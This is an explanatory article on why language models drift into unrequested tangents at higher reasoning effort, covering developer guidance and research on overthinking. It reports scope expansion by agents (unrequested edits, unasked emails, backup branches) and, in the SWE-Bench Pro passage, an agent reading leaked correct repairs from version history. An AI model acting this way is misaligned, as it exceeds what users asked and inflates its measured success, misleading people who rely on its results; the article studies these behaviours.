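# Why AI models drift into unrequested tangents at higher reasoning effort, and how the drift is measured

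## The effort setting and what is reported at its higher levels

Many language models have an effort setting, usually running from low to max, that controls how much the model thinks and works on a request before it answers. Higher levels take longer and cost more, but they often give better results on hard problems. Developers and users also report that at higher levels a model may keep deliberating after it has the answer, add unrequested material to its reply, or change things outside the task. These are all tangents, meaning reasoning, text or actions that were neither requested nor needed.

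Reports of models drifting into unrequested tangents are easy to find, and several come from the companies that build the models. But they are harder to interpret because they mix different behaviours and often leave out the model's effort level.

### Tokens, reasoning and tools

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains the process for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Software splits the user's text into tokens and maps each one to a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation, so a 200-token reply takes 200 passes. The same prompt can lead to few passes or very many, and the effort setting affects how many.

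A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate thinking, in units called reasoning tokens, before its answer. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says models use these tokens to break down a prompt and consider several approaches to it. A single response may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI bills them as output but shows developers only a count and, on request, a summary. Reasoning can use up a request's whole token allowance, in which case the developer is charged but receives no visible text. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together. Anthropic also returns only summaries of the thinking of Claude Fable 5, one of its strongest models. Outsiders who suspect that a model has drifted can therefore often see how much it thought but cannot read its full reasoning.

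Models can also act by making tool calls. A tool call is a block of output that names a tool, such as one that reads or edits a file, and supplies the details it needs. The program around the model carries out the call and returns the result as new input. An agent is a model that does this over many steps, reading files, running code or searching until it treats the task as finished.

Claude produces thinking, tool calls and text for the user in the same loop, and Anthropic charges the same rate for each. Hallie adds that the thinking stays in the model's input for the rest of the turn, so when Claude moves on to writing code, it works from its earlier reasoning as well as any files it has read. A digression in the thinking therefore remains in the input while the model acts, though it may do no harm.

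### From low to max

Anthropic's developer reference page, *Effort*, lists five effort levels. OpenAI uses the same five names and, on some models, adds "none" and "minimal" below them.

| Level | Anthropic's description | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|
| low | Most efficient; large token savings, some loss of capability | Efficient reasoning with a modest increase in waiting time |
| medium | A balance, with moderate token savings | Planning, complex reasoning and judgement; suits most workloads |
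| high | As many tokens as the task needs for excellent results | Hard reasoning, complex debugging, deep planning |
| xhigh | Coding and agent work of over 30 minutes, with budgets in the millions of tokens | Deep research and long agent runs, only where tests show a clear benefit |
| max | Highest capability, no constraint on token spending | Maximum reasoning for the most complex tasks |

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The model receives the effort level as an input alongside the prompt and is trained to respond to it. At a low level, Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at a higher level. The only hard limit is a separate parameter, `max_tokens`, which cuts off the output at a set number of tokens, even if it is unfinished.

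Earlier Claude models use token budgets, so Inspect, a framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has to convert effort levels into budgets for them. UK AISI's *Reasoning* gives these budgets as 4,096 tokens at low effort, 10,000 at medium, 16,000 at high and 32,000 at the top level. A budget of this kind limits how much a model can think, whereas a behavioural signal indicates how the model should work, so the amount of thinking also depends on the task.

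The effort setting also affects much more than the thinking. According to Hallie, at higher effort in Claude Code the model reads more files, verifies more, and gets further through a multi-step task before checking in with the user. At lower levels, Claude is more likely to ask for missing context than to use tokens finding it. In one illustration, the same prompt produces roughly seven times as many tokens at high effort as at a lower level.

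Hallie describes the effort level as setting how thorough and certain the model needs to be before it considers the task done. This is probably the most useful description, because it shows how the benefit and the side effect could have the same cause. In Hallie's example, a debugging plan has three hypotheses, and the first check finds the bug. Claude will then typically note that the other two checks are no longer necessary and skip them. If it needs to be more certain, it is more inclined to run them anyway. This sometimes reveals a second cause, but it can also be only a detour.

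How much a high effort setting changes the work done on an easy task depends on the model. An Anthropic Academy tutorial explains that Claude sizes its work to the problem and that effort shifts this baseline up or down. If so, a trivial request should still get somewhat more work at max than at low. OpenAI's one-page advice sheet, *GPT-5 for Coding*, says that GPT-5 always does some reasoning. For the newer GPT-5.6, according to UK AISI, the setting is only an upper limit, and the model may produce no reasoning tokens on a prompt it judges to be easy, even at the higher levels. Someone who sets GPT-5.6 to max and gets a rambling reply to a simple question therefore cannot assume that long reasoning produced it, but can check the token count to see whether there was any.

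The same level name can also mean different amounts of work on different models, and the default level varies. Most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium, as do most of OpenAI's models. The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 default to max. DeepSeek's V4 Pro accepts requests for low effort but currently runs them at high. Levels can differ even within a model family. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 thinks a different amount at a given level than Claude Sonnet 5 did. It therefore tells developers to run an effort sweep whenever they change models, which means running the same tasks at every level and comparing the results.

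### Overthinking, unrequested material and scope expansion

People use "tangent" for things that happen in different places, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. A web shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but its code grants it only when `total > 50`, so customers are still charged for delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros. The owner reports this to a coding agent and asks it to fix the problem. The fix adds one character, changing `>` to `>=`. An agent that keeps to the task opens the file, makes the change, perhaps runs the existing test for delivery charges, and reports the result in a sentence.

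Overthinking is reasoning that continues without improving the answer, or that makes it worse. Suppose the model spots the wrong operator within its first hundred reasoning tokens. It then considers whether rounding could turn 50 into 49.99, whether the threshold should include tax, and whether somebody chose the strict comparison on purpose, before returning to `>=` several thousand tokens later. The patch is correct, so the owner notices only the longer wait and the higher bill. In another run, the model concludes that the strict comparison was deliberate and leaves the bug in place.

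Unrequested material can appear in the answer even when the thinking was brief and the patch exact. The reply may run to a page, with an account of boundary errors in programming, a table of other ways to write the comparison, and advice on how delivery thresholds affect sales. None of this changes the shop's code, but the owner has to spend time finding the sentence that reports the fix.

Scope expansion is a tangent in the model's actions, where it does more than the task or a different task. Suppose the owner of some code asks an agent to change one character. The agent moves the figure 50 into a settings file, renames the function, adds a safeguard against negative totals that cannot occur, and rewrites the delivery test to match. The owner now has four files to review. A reader can skip a long explanation, but an edit stays in the code until somebody removes it, and any mistake in it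 will affect customers.

Overthinking and scope expansion may well occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model can think for ten minutes and deliver the one-character patch, or restructure the file after hardly thinking at all. The number of reasoning tokens is therefore poor evidence of scope expansion, and the size of a patch is poor evidence of overthinking. When a user complains that a model "went off on a tangent at high effort", it helps to ask whether the tangent was in the reasoning or in the changes the model made.

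A tangent can be correct. While reading the file, for example, the agent may find the same mistake in the rule for discount vouchers. If it mentions this in a closing sentence, most owners would be glad to know. If it also repairs the voucher rule, the repair may be correct, but the owner did not ask for it, could easily miss it, and might have had a reason for the rule. Both the remark and the repair are tangents by the definition above, because the request neither asked for them nor needed them. Their value is a separate judgement that depends on the person and the setting.

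Checking is the hardest case to judge. The owner did not ask for a test run, but an untested fix is hardly finished, so running the delivery test seems to count as needed. Running all of the shop's tests, including those for the payment system, probably does not count as needed for a one-character fix. Competent programmers would disagree about where to draw the line, yet more checking is a large part of what the user pays for at higher effort.

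### What developers report

The plainest description of drift at higher effort is in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers who build on that model. It says that on routine work at higher effort, the model can gather more context and deliberate more than the task needs. The guide supplies an instruction against "unrequested tidying or refactoring at higher effort" (refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does), which includes a reminder that a bug fix does not need surrounding cleanup. It also warns that without steering, the model can elaborate too much, especially at higher settings. Its examples are surveys of options the model will not pursue, long explanations of root causes, heavily structured descriptions of code changes, and code comments that narrate what the next line does.

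That guide links all three behaviours to higher effort. Right beside the first warning, however, Anthropic writes that higher effort often produces excellent verification, sophisticated reasoning and the most rigorous output. The qualifier "routine" is important because reading ten files before changing one line is wasteful in the web shop but may be prudent in a large system where the line has consequences elsewhere. The model has to work out which situation it is in from what the user has told it.

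Anthropic mentions other unrequested actions by Claude Fable 5 without connecting them to effort. The model can occasionally draft an email nobody asked for, or create backup branches of the code as a precaution. These actions might be just as frequent at medium effort, and their appearance in the same guide doesn't show that they belong to high effort. Anthropic also lists staying in scope among the model's improvements over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, at least for office work such as financial analysis and spreadsheets, so the tendency to do too much evidently varies with the kind of work.

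The same caution applies to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, which warns that the model can expand the scope of a task by adding steps the user did not request or by applying its own judgement about what the task should be. The second is arguably more serious, because the user may get a finished piece of work that answers a different question. Anthropic names no effort level at which either happens, so the passage shows that Claude Opus 5 has the tendency but not whether raising the effort makes it stronger. Anthropic also describes excessive checking by this model, but attributes it to prompts that tell the model to verify work it already verifies unasked.

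The Academy tutorial links drift directly to effort for Claude models in general. Anthropic lists three signs that the effort level is too high: replies get wordier without getting better, the scope expands past what the user asked for, or the model reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it, and then abandons it. The signs of too little effort are missed instructions and long work that wraps up early. When users suspect the level is too high, Anthropic advises them to lower it and see whether the problem goes away. One such trial proves little, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt on a second run, but a user who repeats it over several tasks would learn more about how effort affects their own work than a general guide could show.

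Anthropic's statements about effort and wordy answers do not quite agree. According to the reference page, effort affects all tokens, including text, and both the tutorial and the Claude Fable 5 guide associate higher effort with longer or more elaborate replies. But Anthropic tells developers that effort in Claude Opus 5 controls how much the model thinks rather than how much it says, and that lowering it does not reliably shorten the visible response. Users who get padded answers from that model are therefore better off asking for brevity in the prompt than lowering the effort setting. For the later Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reports that effort barely changes the length of replies. The discrepancy is surely due in part to differences between the models. Length also does not measure relevance, since two 300-word replies can contain very different amounts of unrequested material.

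OpenAI's advice on GPT-5 concentrates on tools. In *GPT-5 prompting guide*, Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025) explain that the effort parameter controls both how hard the model thinks and how willingly it calls tools. They say that by default the model gathers context thoroughly to make sure its answer is correct. For developers who want to narrow this behaviour, including by limiting "tangential tool-calling action", they first suggest lowering the reasoning effort, which reduces how deeply the model explores and shortens the wait. They add that many workflows give consistent results at medium or even low effort. For developers who want more autonomy and persistence from the model, they recommend raising the effort.

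The tangential tool calls that Kotha and colleagues discuss are mostly searches and reads, which cost time and money but leave the user's files alone. They are not yet scope expansion of the kind in the web shop example, where four files were edited. Still, with this advice OpenAI in effect acknowledges that the effort level influences how far the model strays in its actions as well as how long it thinks. Kotha and colleagues also offer a blunter remedy, a fixed budget in the prompt, and their example allows at most two tool calls. The GPT-5 coding sheet has similar advice for users who find that the model overthinks simple problems, which is to be more specific or choose a lower effort level.

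GPT-5 also has a separate verbosity control, which influences the length of the final answer rather than the thinking. OpenAI provides both controls, which suggests that the two lengths don't always change together in practice, much as with Claude Opus 5.

OpenAI has described related habits in its more recent models, generally without tying them to an effort level. *Using GPT-5.6* calls that model proactive and persistent, and recommends that developers require confirmation before any material expansion of scope. *Using GPT-6* notes that GPT-6 Astra may run broader tests than a small coding task requires. The newest guidance, *Using GPT-6.2*, describes a benefit of higher effort, which can help the model persist through the final checks on complex or long-running work.

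Hallie, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, is more reassuring than some of these guides. Hallie writes that Claude is more disposed to double-check at higher levels but generally will not inflate its usage on simple tasks, and that the team watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. Hallie's "generally" and the Claude Fable 5 guide's "can" are compatible if a simple task at high effort usually stays simple but sometimes does not. Neither source gives a rate, which matters because a habit that appears in one routine task out of fifty is a nuisance, while one that appears in a third of them would be a reason to change the default.

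Developers have little motive to invent faults in their own products, and they see far more use of their models than anyone outside. It is therefore reasonable to accept that the behaviours exist and that developers have seen them grow with effort in at least some models. But all the developers' statements come from manuals, which offer remedies without counts of how often the behaviours occur, and which do not report whether anyone compared the same tasks at low and at max effort before writing the advice.

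### Accounts from users

The best documented user account comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI and tested GPT-5 before its release. Kotha and colleagues report that Cursor's standing instructions urged the model to gather information thoroughly and make sure it had the full picture. Older models had needed this encouragement, but on smaller tasks it often led GPT-5 to call the search tool repeatedly when it already had enough information to proceed. After the team softened the wording, the model made better choices about when to search and when to rely on its own knowledge.

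Kotha and colleagues do not give the effort level at which Cursor was running the model. Cursor changed the prompt, and the change helped, so the account is better evidence about instructions than about effort. It does show that a model can make clearly tangential tool calls for a reason with no obvious connection to the effort setting. Anyone who sees repeated searching at high effort would have to rule out the prompt as the cause before attributing it to effort.

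Cursor's team also found GPT-5's messages too long. They often included status updates and post-task summaries that were technically relevant but disrupted the user's flow. These are a fair example of unrequested material that contains no error. The team dealt with the length by setting the verbosity control to low. The effort level is again unknown.

Other reports are public only in aggregate. In a guide to building products with GPT-5, OpenAI names overthinking and overly verbose answers as common pitfalls. The phrase implies that many customers have run into them, but it doesn't specify how many or which effort levels they used.

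Single anecdotes also need careful reading. Suppose a user complains that a model took 45 minutes over a small configuration edit. If the user does not know the effort level, the story cannot show that high effort was the cause. The duration would not identify the behaviour either, because the model could have spent the time on circular reasoning, repeated checks, edits to unrelated files, or waiting for a slow tool. Telling these apart would take the effort level, the number of reasoning tokens and a list of the files that the model read and changed.

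## Reasoning that continues after the answer is found

Researchers have measured overthinking more closely than any other kind of drift. If a question has a known answer, they can look for where the model first reached it and count everything that came after.

In the typical case, a model working on a maths problem writes a line that contains the correct result but keeps reasoning. It stops only when it produces a special token that marks the end of its reasoning, and right after the result some other token, such as the first word of a new check, may be more likely. The model may then redo the calculation, restate the result or try a second method. Most of the time it keeps the result, and the extra reasoning only adds time and expense. Sometimes it rejects the correct result and finishes with a wrong answer.

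Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, give an example in which a model derives the correct answer in 500 tokens and then produces another 452 before it stops. To find out how common this is, they calculated the ratio of the first correct step (RFCS):

`RFCS = step at which the correct answer first appears / total number of steps`

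An RFCS of 1 means the model stopped as soon as it had the answer, and 0.5 means half of the steps came afterwards. Huang and colleagues ran three small open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. For every model, more than half of the responses that ended with the correct answer had an RFCS below 1. Qwen3-8B, the most capable of the three, did not do substantially better on this measure than the weakest.

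RFCS is easy to calculate, but it relies on spotting the answer in the text. If a model guesses a number and then needs ten more steps to establish that it is right, RFCS counts those steps as surplus. It also leaves out responses that end in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the extra reasoning did any harm.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A more direct way to find the crossing point is to cut a finished line of reasoning at successive places and make the model answer from the part before each cut. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. It divides the completed reasoning at blank lines into steps of about 256 tokens. At each boundary, it keeps the text up to that point, adds the marker that ends the thinking, and has the model write its final answer 16 times.

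This gives two numbers for each cut *k*. `L(k)` is the number of reasoning tokens kept, and `P(k)` is the share of the 16 answers that are correct. At `k = 0` the model answers with no thinking at all, and at `k = n` it has its complete reasoning. Guan and colleagues call the earliest cut with the highest accuracy `k*`, and define two measures from it:

`Overthinking Ratio: OR = 1 − L(k*) / L(n)`

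`Accuracy Degradation: AD = P(k*) − P(n)`

OR is the share of reasoning tokens that came after accuracy had peaked. AD is the accuracy lost between the peak and the end.

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, use a similar procedure but take one answer at each cut. They force it by adding a sentence in which the model announces that it has suddenly got the answer. The shortest piece of reasoning from which the model answers correctly is its minimum reasoning budget for that question, which they count in lines of reasoning rather than tokens. If the model continues past this point and still ends correctly, they call it verbose overthinking. If it ends wrongly, they call it harmful overthinking, and they report how often that happens:

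`H = questions answered correctly at some cut but wrongly at the end / all questions`

An example with invented numbers shows how the measures differ. Suppose a model reasons for 2,000 tokens in five equal steps, and a researcher collects 16 answers at each cut.

| Steps kept | Tokens kept | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 |
| 2 | 800 | 16 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 16 |
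| 4 | 1,600 | 14 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 12 |

Accuracy first peaks after two steps, so OR is 1 − 800/2,000, or 60%. Accuracy then falls from 100% at the peak to 75% at the end, so AD is 25 percentage points. If the correct answer first appears in the text of step two, and the original response also ended with that answer, RFCS is 2/5, or 0.4.

If a researcher takes only one answer at each cut, the minimum reasoning budget they measure depends on luck. The answer after the first step has a 10 in 16 chance of being correct. If it is correct, the researcher would put the budget at 400 tokens, although the model is still wrong more than a third of the time at that point. Even with no thinking, the chance of a correct answer is one in four.

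### Wasted reasoning and harmful reasoning

Guan and colleagues tested six open models of up to about 32 billion parameters on 963 questions, collecting 16 separate lines of reasoning per question from each model. OR averaged 64.3% across the models and ranged from 41.1% to 74.4%, which means that nearly two thirds of the reasoning came after the peak. AD averaged 9.03 points and ranged from 5.64 to 13.40, so the models would have been about nine points more accurate on average if each line of reasoning had stopped at its best point.

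The model with the highest OR, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, also had the lowest AD. It reasoned for a long time after its accuracy had peaked but rarely talked itself out of a correct answer. The benchmarks differ in a similar way, as these averages over the six models show:

| Benchmark | Correct with no thinking | Correct with full thinking | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
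| AIME (harder competition maths) | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |

MATH has the most redundancy but the least loss, while GPQA has less redundancy and the most loss. The number of surplus tokens is therefore a poor indicator of whether the extra reasoning harmed the final answer.

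High accuracy on MATH explains some of this contrast. The models get about 95% of it right with full thinking, so they could not lose much more than five points. But AIME leaves room for a larger loss, and its AD is still under five points. GPQA is multiple choice, so half-finished reasoning can land on the right letter by luck and then move off it. This is much less likely on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Luck probably explains part of GPQA's high AD, but it can't explain the loss on LiveCodeBench, where the answer is a working program.

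The figures are also somewhat inflated. AD cannot be negative, because the peak is by definition at least as good as the end, so random variation between answers always raises it. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the results with only 4 of the 16 answers at each cut, OR rose from 64.3% to 74.7% and AD from 9.0 to 11.1 points. Using more than 16 answers would presumably make both lower than they were with 16.

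OR also counts failed attempts at hard questions as redundant reasoning, even though the model never reached a correct answer to stop at. If a model never gets a question right, its accuracy is zero at every cut, so the earliest "peak" is at the very start and OR is 100%.

Caldarella and colleagues report larger losses. A Qwen3 model answered 55.8% of GPQA questions correctly without intervention, and would have reached 77.9% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. On AIME 2025 the figures were 58.3% and 91.7%, so H was 33.3%. Five models that read both images and text would have gained an average of nearly ten points from ideal stopping.

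The AIME result is far from the 4.88 points that Guan and colleagues found. The models and questions differ, but the measure probably also explains part of the gap. The Qwen3 model wrote an average of 372.5 lines per AIME problem, and a failed problem counts as harmful overthinking if cutting the reasoning at any one of those lines gives a correct answer. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing is easier. This argument is reasonable, although the two formats also involve different questions.

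They also used another model to examine why the models with image input abandoned correct answers. It compared the last correct point with the wrong ending in 4,842 cases and labelled the main error. Calculation mistakes were never the most common cause. Models mostly misread the image on a second look or changed the answer for reasons that did not follow. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then switched to herring, although its own explanation had herring increasing. The category of logical errors also includes irrelevant detours, which can have a separate cause, such as a distracting detail in the question, but the published shares do not distinguish detours from contradictions.

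### Simple questions

Overthinking is easiest to see on simple questions. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on tasks such as school arithmetic, dates and factual recall. Some of the models can run with thinking on or off, so the same model can be compared in both modes. On simple questions, thinking took five to twenty times as long and brought little or no improvement.

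For Qwen3-235B-A22B, the largest model tested, the benefit of thinking depended strongly on the difficulty of the problem. On the easiest school maths problems, thinking raised accuracy from 97.4% to 100%, while the average response grew from 47 to 320 words. On GSM8k, a harder set of school problems, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5%. On the hardest date calculations, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 45.4%, but the model still got most questions wrong after writing more than 3,300 words on each.

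Zhang and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the reasoning of four large models into separate attempts at an answer and to label how each attempt related to the one before. They found two main patterns. Three of the models, including Qwen3-32B, gradually reached the right answer and then checked it repeatedly. Qwen3-235B-A22B often found the right answer early but kept trying alternatives, and sometimes abandoned the right one.

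Their labels include "Sidetrack", for rambling that seems unrelated to the question, but they identify excessive checking and excessive exploration as the main drivers of overthinking. Excessive checking, such as counting 1,000 days forward three times, wastes effort but stays on the question.

### Does higher effort lose tasks that lower effort solves?

The studies so far mostly cut short or switch off a model's reasoning. They show that models keep reasoning after they find the answer, but they do not compare effort levels. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compares them by running eight models at several levels on four benchmarks, with the same tasks and prompts at every level.

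Higher effort usually raised the total score. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, solved 49.4% at low effort and 70.8% at xhigh. But all eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol solved five more tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

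The extra thinking may not have caused the failures on those eight tasks. The models attempted each task only once per level, and their responses vary from one attempt to the next. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task at either level will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one a quarter of the time, even though effort makes no difference.

Sun and colleagues therefore looked at DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks with four runs at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. All five models still lost tasks between every pair of neighbouring levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh.

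Even so, four runs at each level do not rule out chance. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each run at either level, it will solve it at least once in four lower-effort runs 59% of the time and fail all four higher-effort runs 41% of the time. Both will happen about 24% of the time, so hard tasks will keep appearing as losses under the stricter rule. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the losses persist "at rates comparable to chance" and do not claim that higher effort made the tasks harder for the model. To show that, they would need enough runs of each task to compare its success rates at the two levels.

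*BDH-CQ* (2026) partly avoids this problem because its model gave identical output whenever the same request was repeated. On 400 visual puzzles, the standard effort level solved 13 that the minimum level missed, and the minimum level solved 6 that the standard level missed. Random variation between runs cannot explain those six. The evidence is limited, though, because this model reasons internally instead of writing its reasoning out, and a split of 13 to 6 is too even to show that either level is better (p = 0.167).

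The evidence that more effort can lower a model's overall score is somewhat stronger. *CaveBench* (2026) tested physical reasoning from images with 200 questions. From low to high effort, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%, or from 31 correct answers to 16. Even under the least favourable assumption, that Gemini answered none of the same questions correctly at both levels, chance alone would produce a difference this large only about 4% of the time. However, the questions come in groups of ten about the same scene, so they are not fully independent.

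A model can also score lower at high effort because it takes longer to respond, even if its reasoning is no worse. In *LOLPlay* (2026), where models play the video game League of Legends in real time, GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, where its response time more than doubled.

Sun and colleagues' results on tasks that a model solved at every effort level are more informative about overthinking, because the extra work on those tasks did not turn a failure into a success. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of repairs to real software, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, and the number of times the agent called the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Sun and colleagues also had a model label what the agents were doing. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels,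 the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. This fits Hallie's account of effort as a threshold for how certain the model needs to be before it stops.

Agents at higher effort also used different methods. The original SWE-Bench Pro environment accidentally included the correct repairs in its version history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read them in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model solved 59.1% of the 44 tasks at both levels. Some of the apparent benefit of higher effort on this benchmark therefore came from reading the correct repairs.

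### Stopping earlier

If a model often has the answer long before it finishes reasoning, an obvious remedy is to stop it sooner. Guan and colleagues calculated that cutting each line of reasoning at the ideal point would match the accuracy of full thinking with only 14.2% of the tokens. But finding that point requires the answer key, and the three published stopping methods they tested all did worse than ideal stopping.

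A practical stopping rule can use only what is visible while the model is working. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the model's answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. With two steps, the average length of the reasoning fell from 17.2 lines to 5.1, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. A stable answer can still be wrong, and some models would have corrected a mistake if they had been allowed to continue.

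They also report that early stopping with a five-step rule increased harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. The size of that increase is doubtful, because shortened reasoning cannot contain a correct answer that the full version lacked. If both figures came from the same responses, the rate could be at most 12.3% at the accuracy they report. It is safer to conclude that the rule saved tokens without making the models more reliable.

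Zhang and colleagues gave two models a set of difficult date calculations and stopped them after two consecutive checks of the same answer. This roughly halved the length of both models' responses, but accuracy rose for one and fell for the other. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which tends to wander away from correct answers, improved from 52.9% to 62.2%. Qwen3-32B, which reaches the right answer late, fell from 83.8% to 68.9%. Allowing Qwen3-32B a third check raised its accuracy to 80.2% and still cut the length by about 40%, so checks that look redundant in one model evidently improve accuracy in another.

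Huang and colleagues instead search for reasoning that ends at a good point. Their method, SAGE, keeps a few partial lines of reasoning at a time and samples several possible next steps for each. It then scores every candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens, which is a measure of how confident the model is in the whole path:

`score = (sum of the log-probabilities of all tokens so far) / (number of tokens so far)`

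SAGE keeps the highest-scoring candidates and accepts a line of reasoning when one of its steps ends with the end-of-thinking token. The paths it finds tend to be shorter and more accurate than ordinary ones. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that models "implicitly know" when to stop. A more cautious reading is that short, correct paths are already among those a model is likely to produce, but picking one token at a time often misses them.

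SAGE-RL builds this search into training, because running it for every question would take a lot of computation. For each practice problem, the model produces eight responses, two with SAGE and six in the usual way, and training reinforces the correct ones. The reward does not penalise length. A reward for correctness alone gives a model little reason to be brief, but a length penalty can teach it to skip reasoning that it needs. According to The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution*, models trained with SAGE-RL scored 2.1% higher on average across six maths benchmarks and used 44.1% fewer tokens.

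Part of that gain comes from ordinary training rather than SAGE. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 91.6% with an average response of 3,871 tokens. Training on the same problems without SAGE raised the score to 92.0% and cut the average to 3,219 tokens, while SAGE-RL raised it to 93.0% and cut the average to 2,141. Qwen3-8B, the strongest model in the study, sometimes lost a little accuracy. On AIME 2025, one version of SAGE-RL halved its token use but lowered its score from 67.3% to 66.0%. The method clearly shortens reasoning in small models on maths problems, but whether it would do the same for a large agent is unknown.

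Users cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can choose the effort level. Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest level and moving to the highest only if a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% with xhigh alone to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. Part of the improvement comes from having a second try. On DeepSWE, two attempts at xhigh solved 79.9% of tasks at $6.04 per task, while a low attempt followed by one at xhigh solved 76.8% at $3.80 per task.

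### Beyond the final answer

An agent's answer often doesn't appear at a single moment, so researchers need another way to tell whether its reasoning was redundant. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, deleted the reasoning that looked unnecessary and let the agent continue without it. A language model marked three kinds of waste: repeating already available information, fetching the same information again, and padding. It marked detours separately, because a path that leads nowhere may have been sensible to try.

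When the agent Kimi K3 worked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, deleting the reasoning marked as waste partway through a run left the success rate unchanged at each of the three points tested. This deletion altered the agent's next action in only 3.0% of cases, compared with 25.0% for deleting all earlier reasoning. Removing waste continuously during the run cut 41% to 46% of the reasoning on two benchmarks and largely preserved performance. The one clear exception was on MCP-Atlas, which tests tool use, where deleting the marked text after the first turn lowered success from 75.3% to 65.6%. An early restatement of the task that looks like padding may therefore help the agent keep track of what it is doing.

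This is better evidence of redundancy than the position of the first correct answer, because it tests what happens without the extra reasoning. But it still depends on tasks that can be scored automatically, and nearly all the evidence on overthinking comes from problems with one right answer or a clear pass mark. A request for advice, a design or a summary has no agreed point at which the model is finished, and more reasoning may improve the result in ways that can't be measured with an answer key.

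Most of the surplus reasoning in these studies also stays on topic. In the web shop example, a model that uses thousands of tokens on rounding and tax before changing `>` to `>=` is overthinking, but its reasoning still concerns the delivery charge. If it used the same number of tokens to plan a new discount page, it would have drifted from the request. OR would be the same in both cases because it counts tokens regardless of their subject, so distinguishing the two requires comparing the reasoning with what the user asked for.

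## Irrelevant details that lead longer reasoning astray

A distractor is a detail in the prompt that is irrelevant to the answer. Noticing one is harmless if the model then ignores it, but longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to write about the detail and build on what it has written. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed questions on which this might happen. "Inverse scaling" here means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

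### How two games became 26

One test question goes roughly like this. You have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they are imported, and a 61% chance that they came from particular people. A friend thinks it very unlikely that you have more than 38 games, and very likely that the number is divisible by 2. How many games do you have? The answer is two, because the first sentence lists both games and the later details don't add any.

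With thinking switched off, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered 2. With a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens, it also considered early on that there might be just two games, but then wrote that 13% and 61% were oddly precise and might be a hint. It looked for an even number below 38 that was related to the percentages and found 26, which is 13 × 2. Later it returned to the plain reading, dropped it again, took the word "calculate" as a sign that counting was not enough, and answered 26.

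The model was probably building on its own earlier text, which stays in its input as it reasons. At the start, 13% is one number in a short prompt. Once the model has described it as a possible clue, multiplied it and checked the result against the friend's remarks, its input contains part of an argument for 26. The model may then be more likely to continue that argument than to drop it.

### Evidence that models follow their own text

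Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* They placed irrelevant reasoning, taken from a different question, at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. When asked directly, the large models nearly always recognised that such thoughts did not address the right question, but accuracy dropped sharply when the same thoughts appeared in the models' own reasoning.

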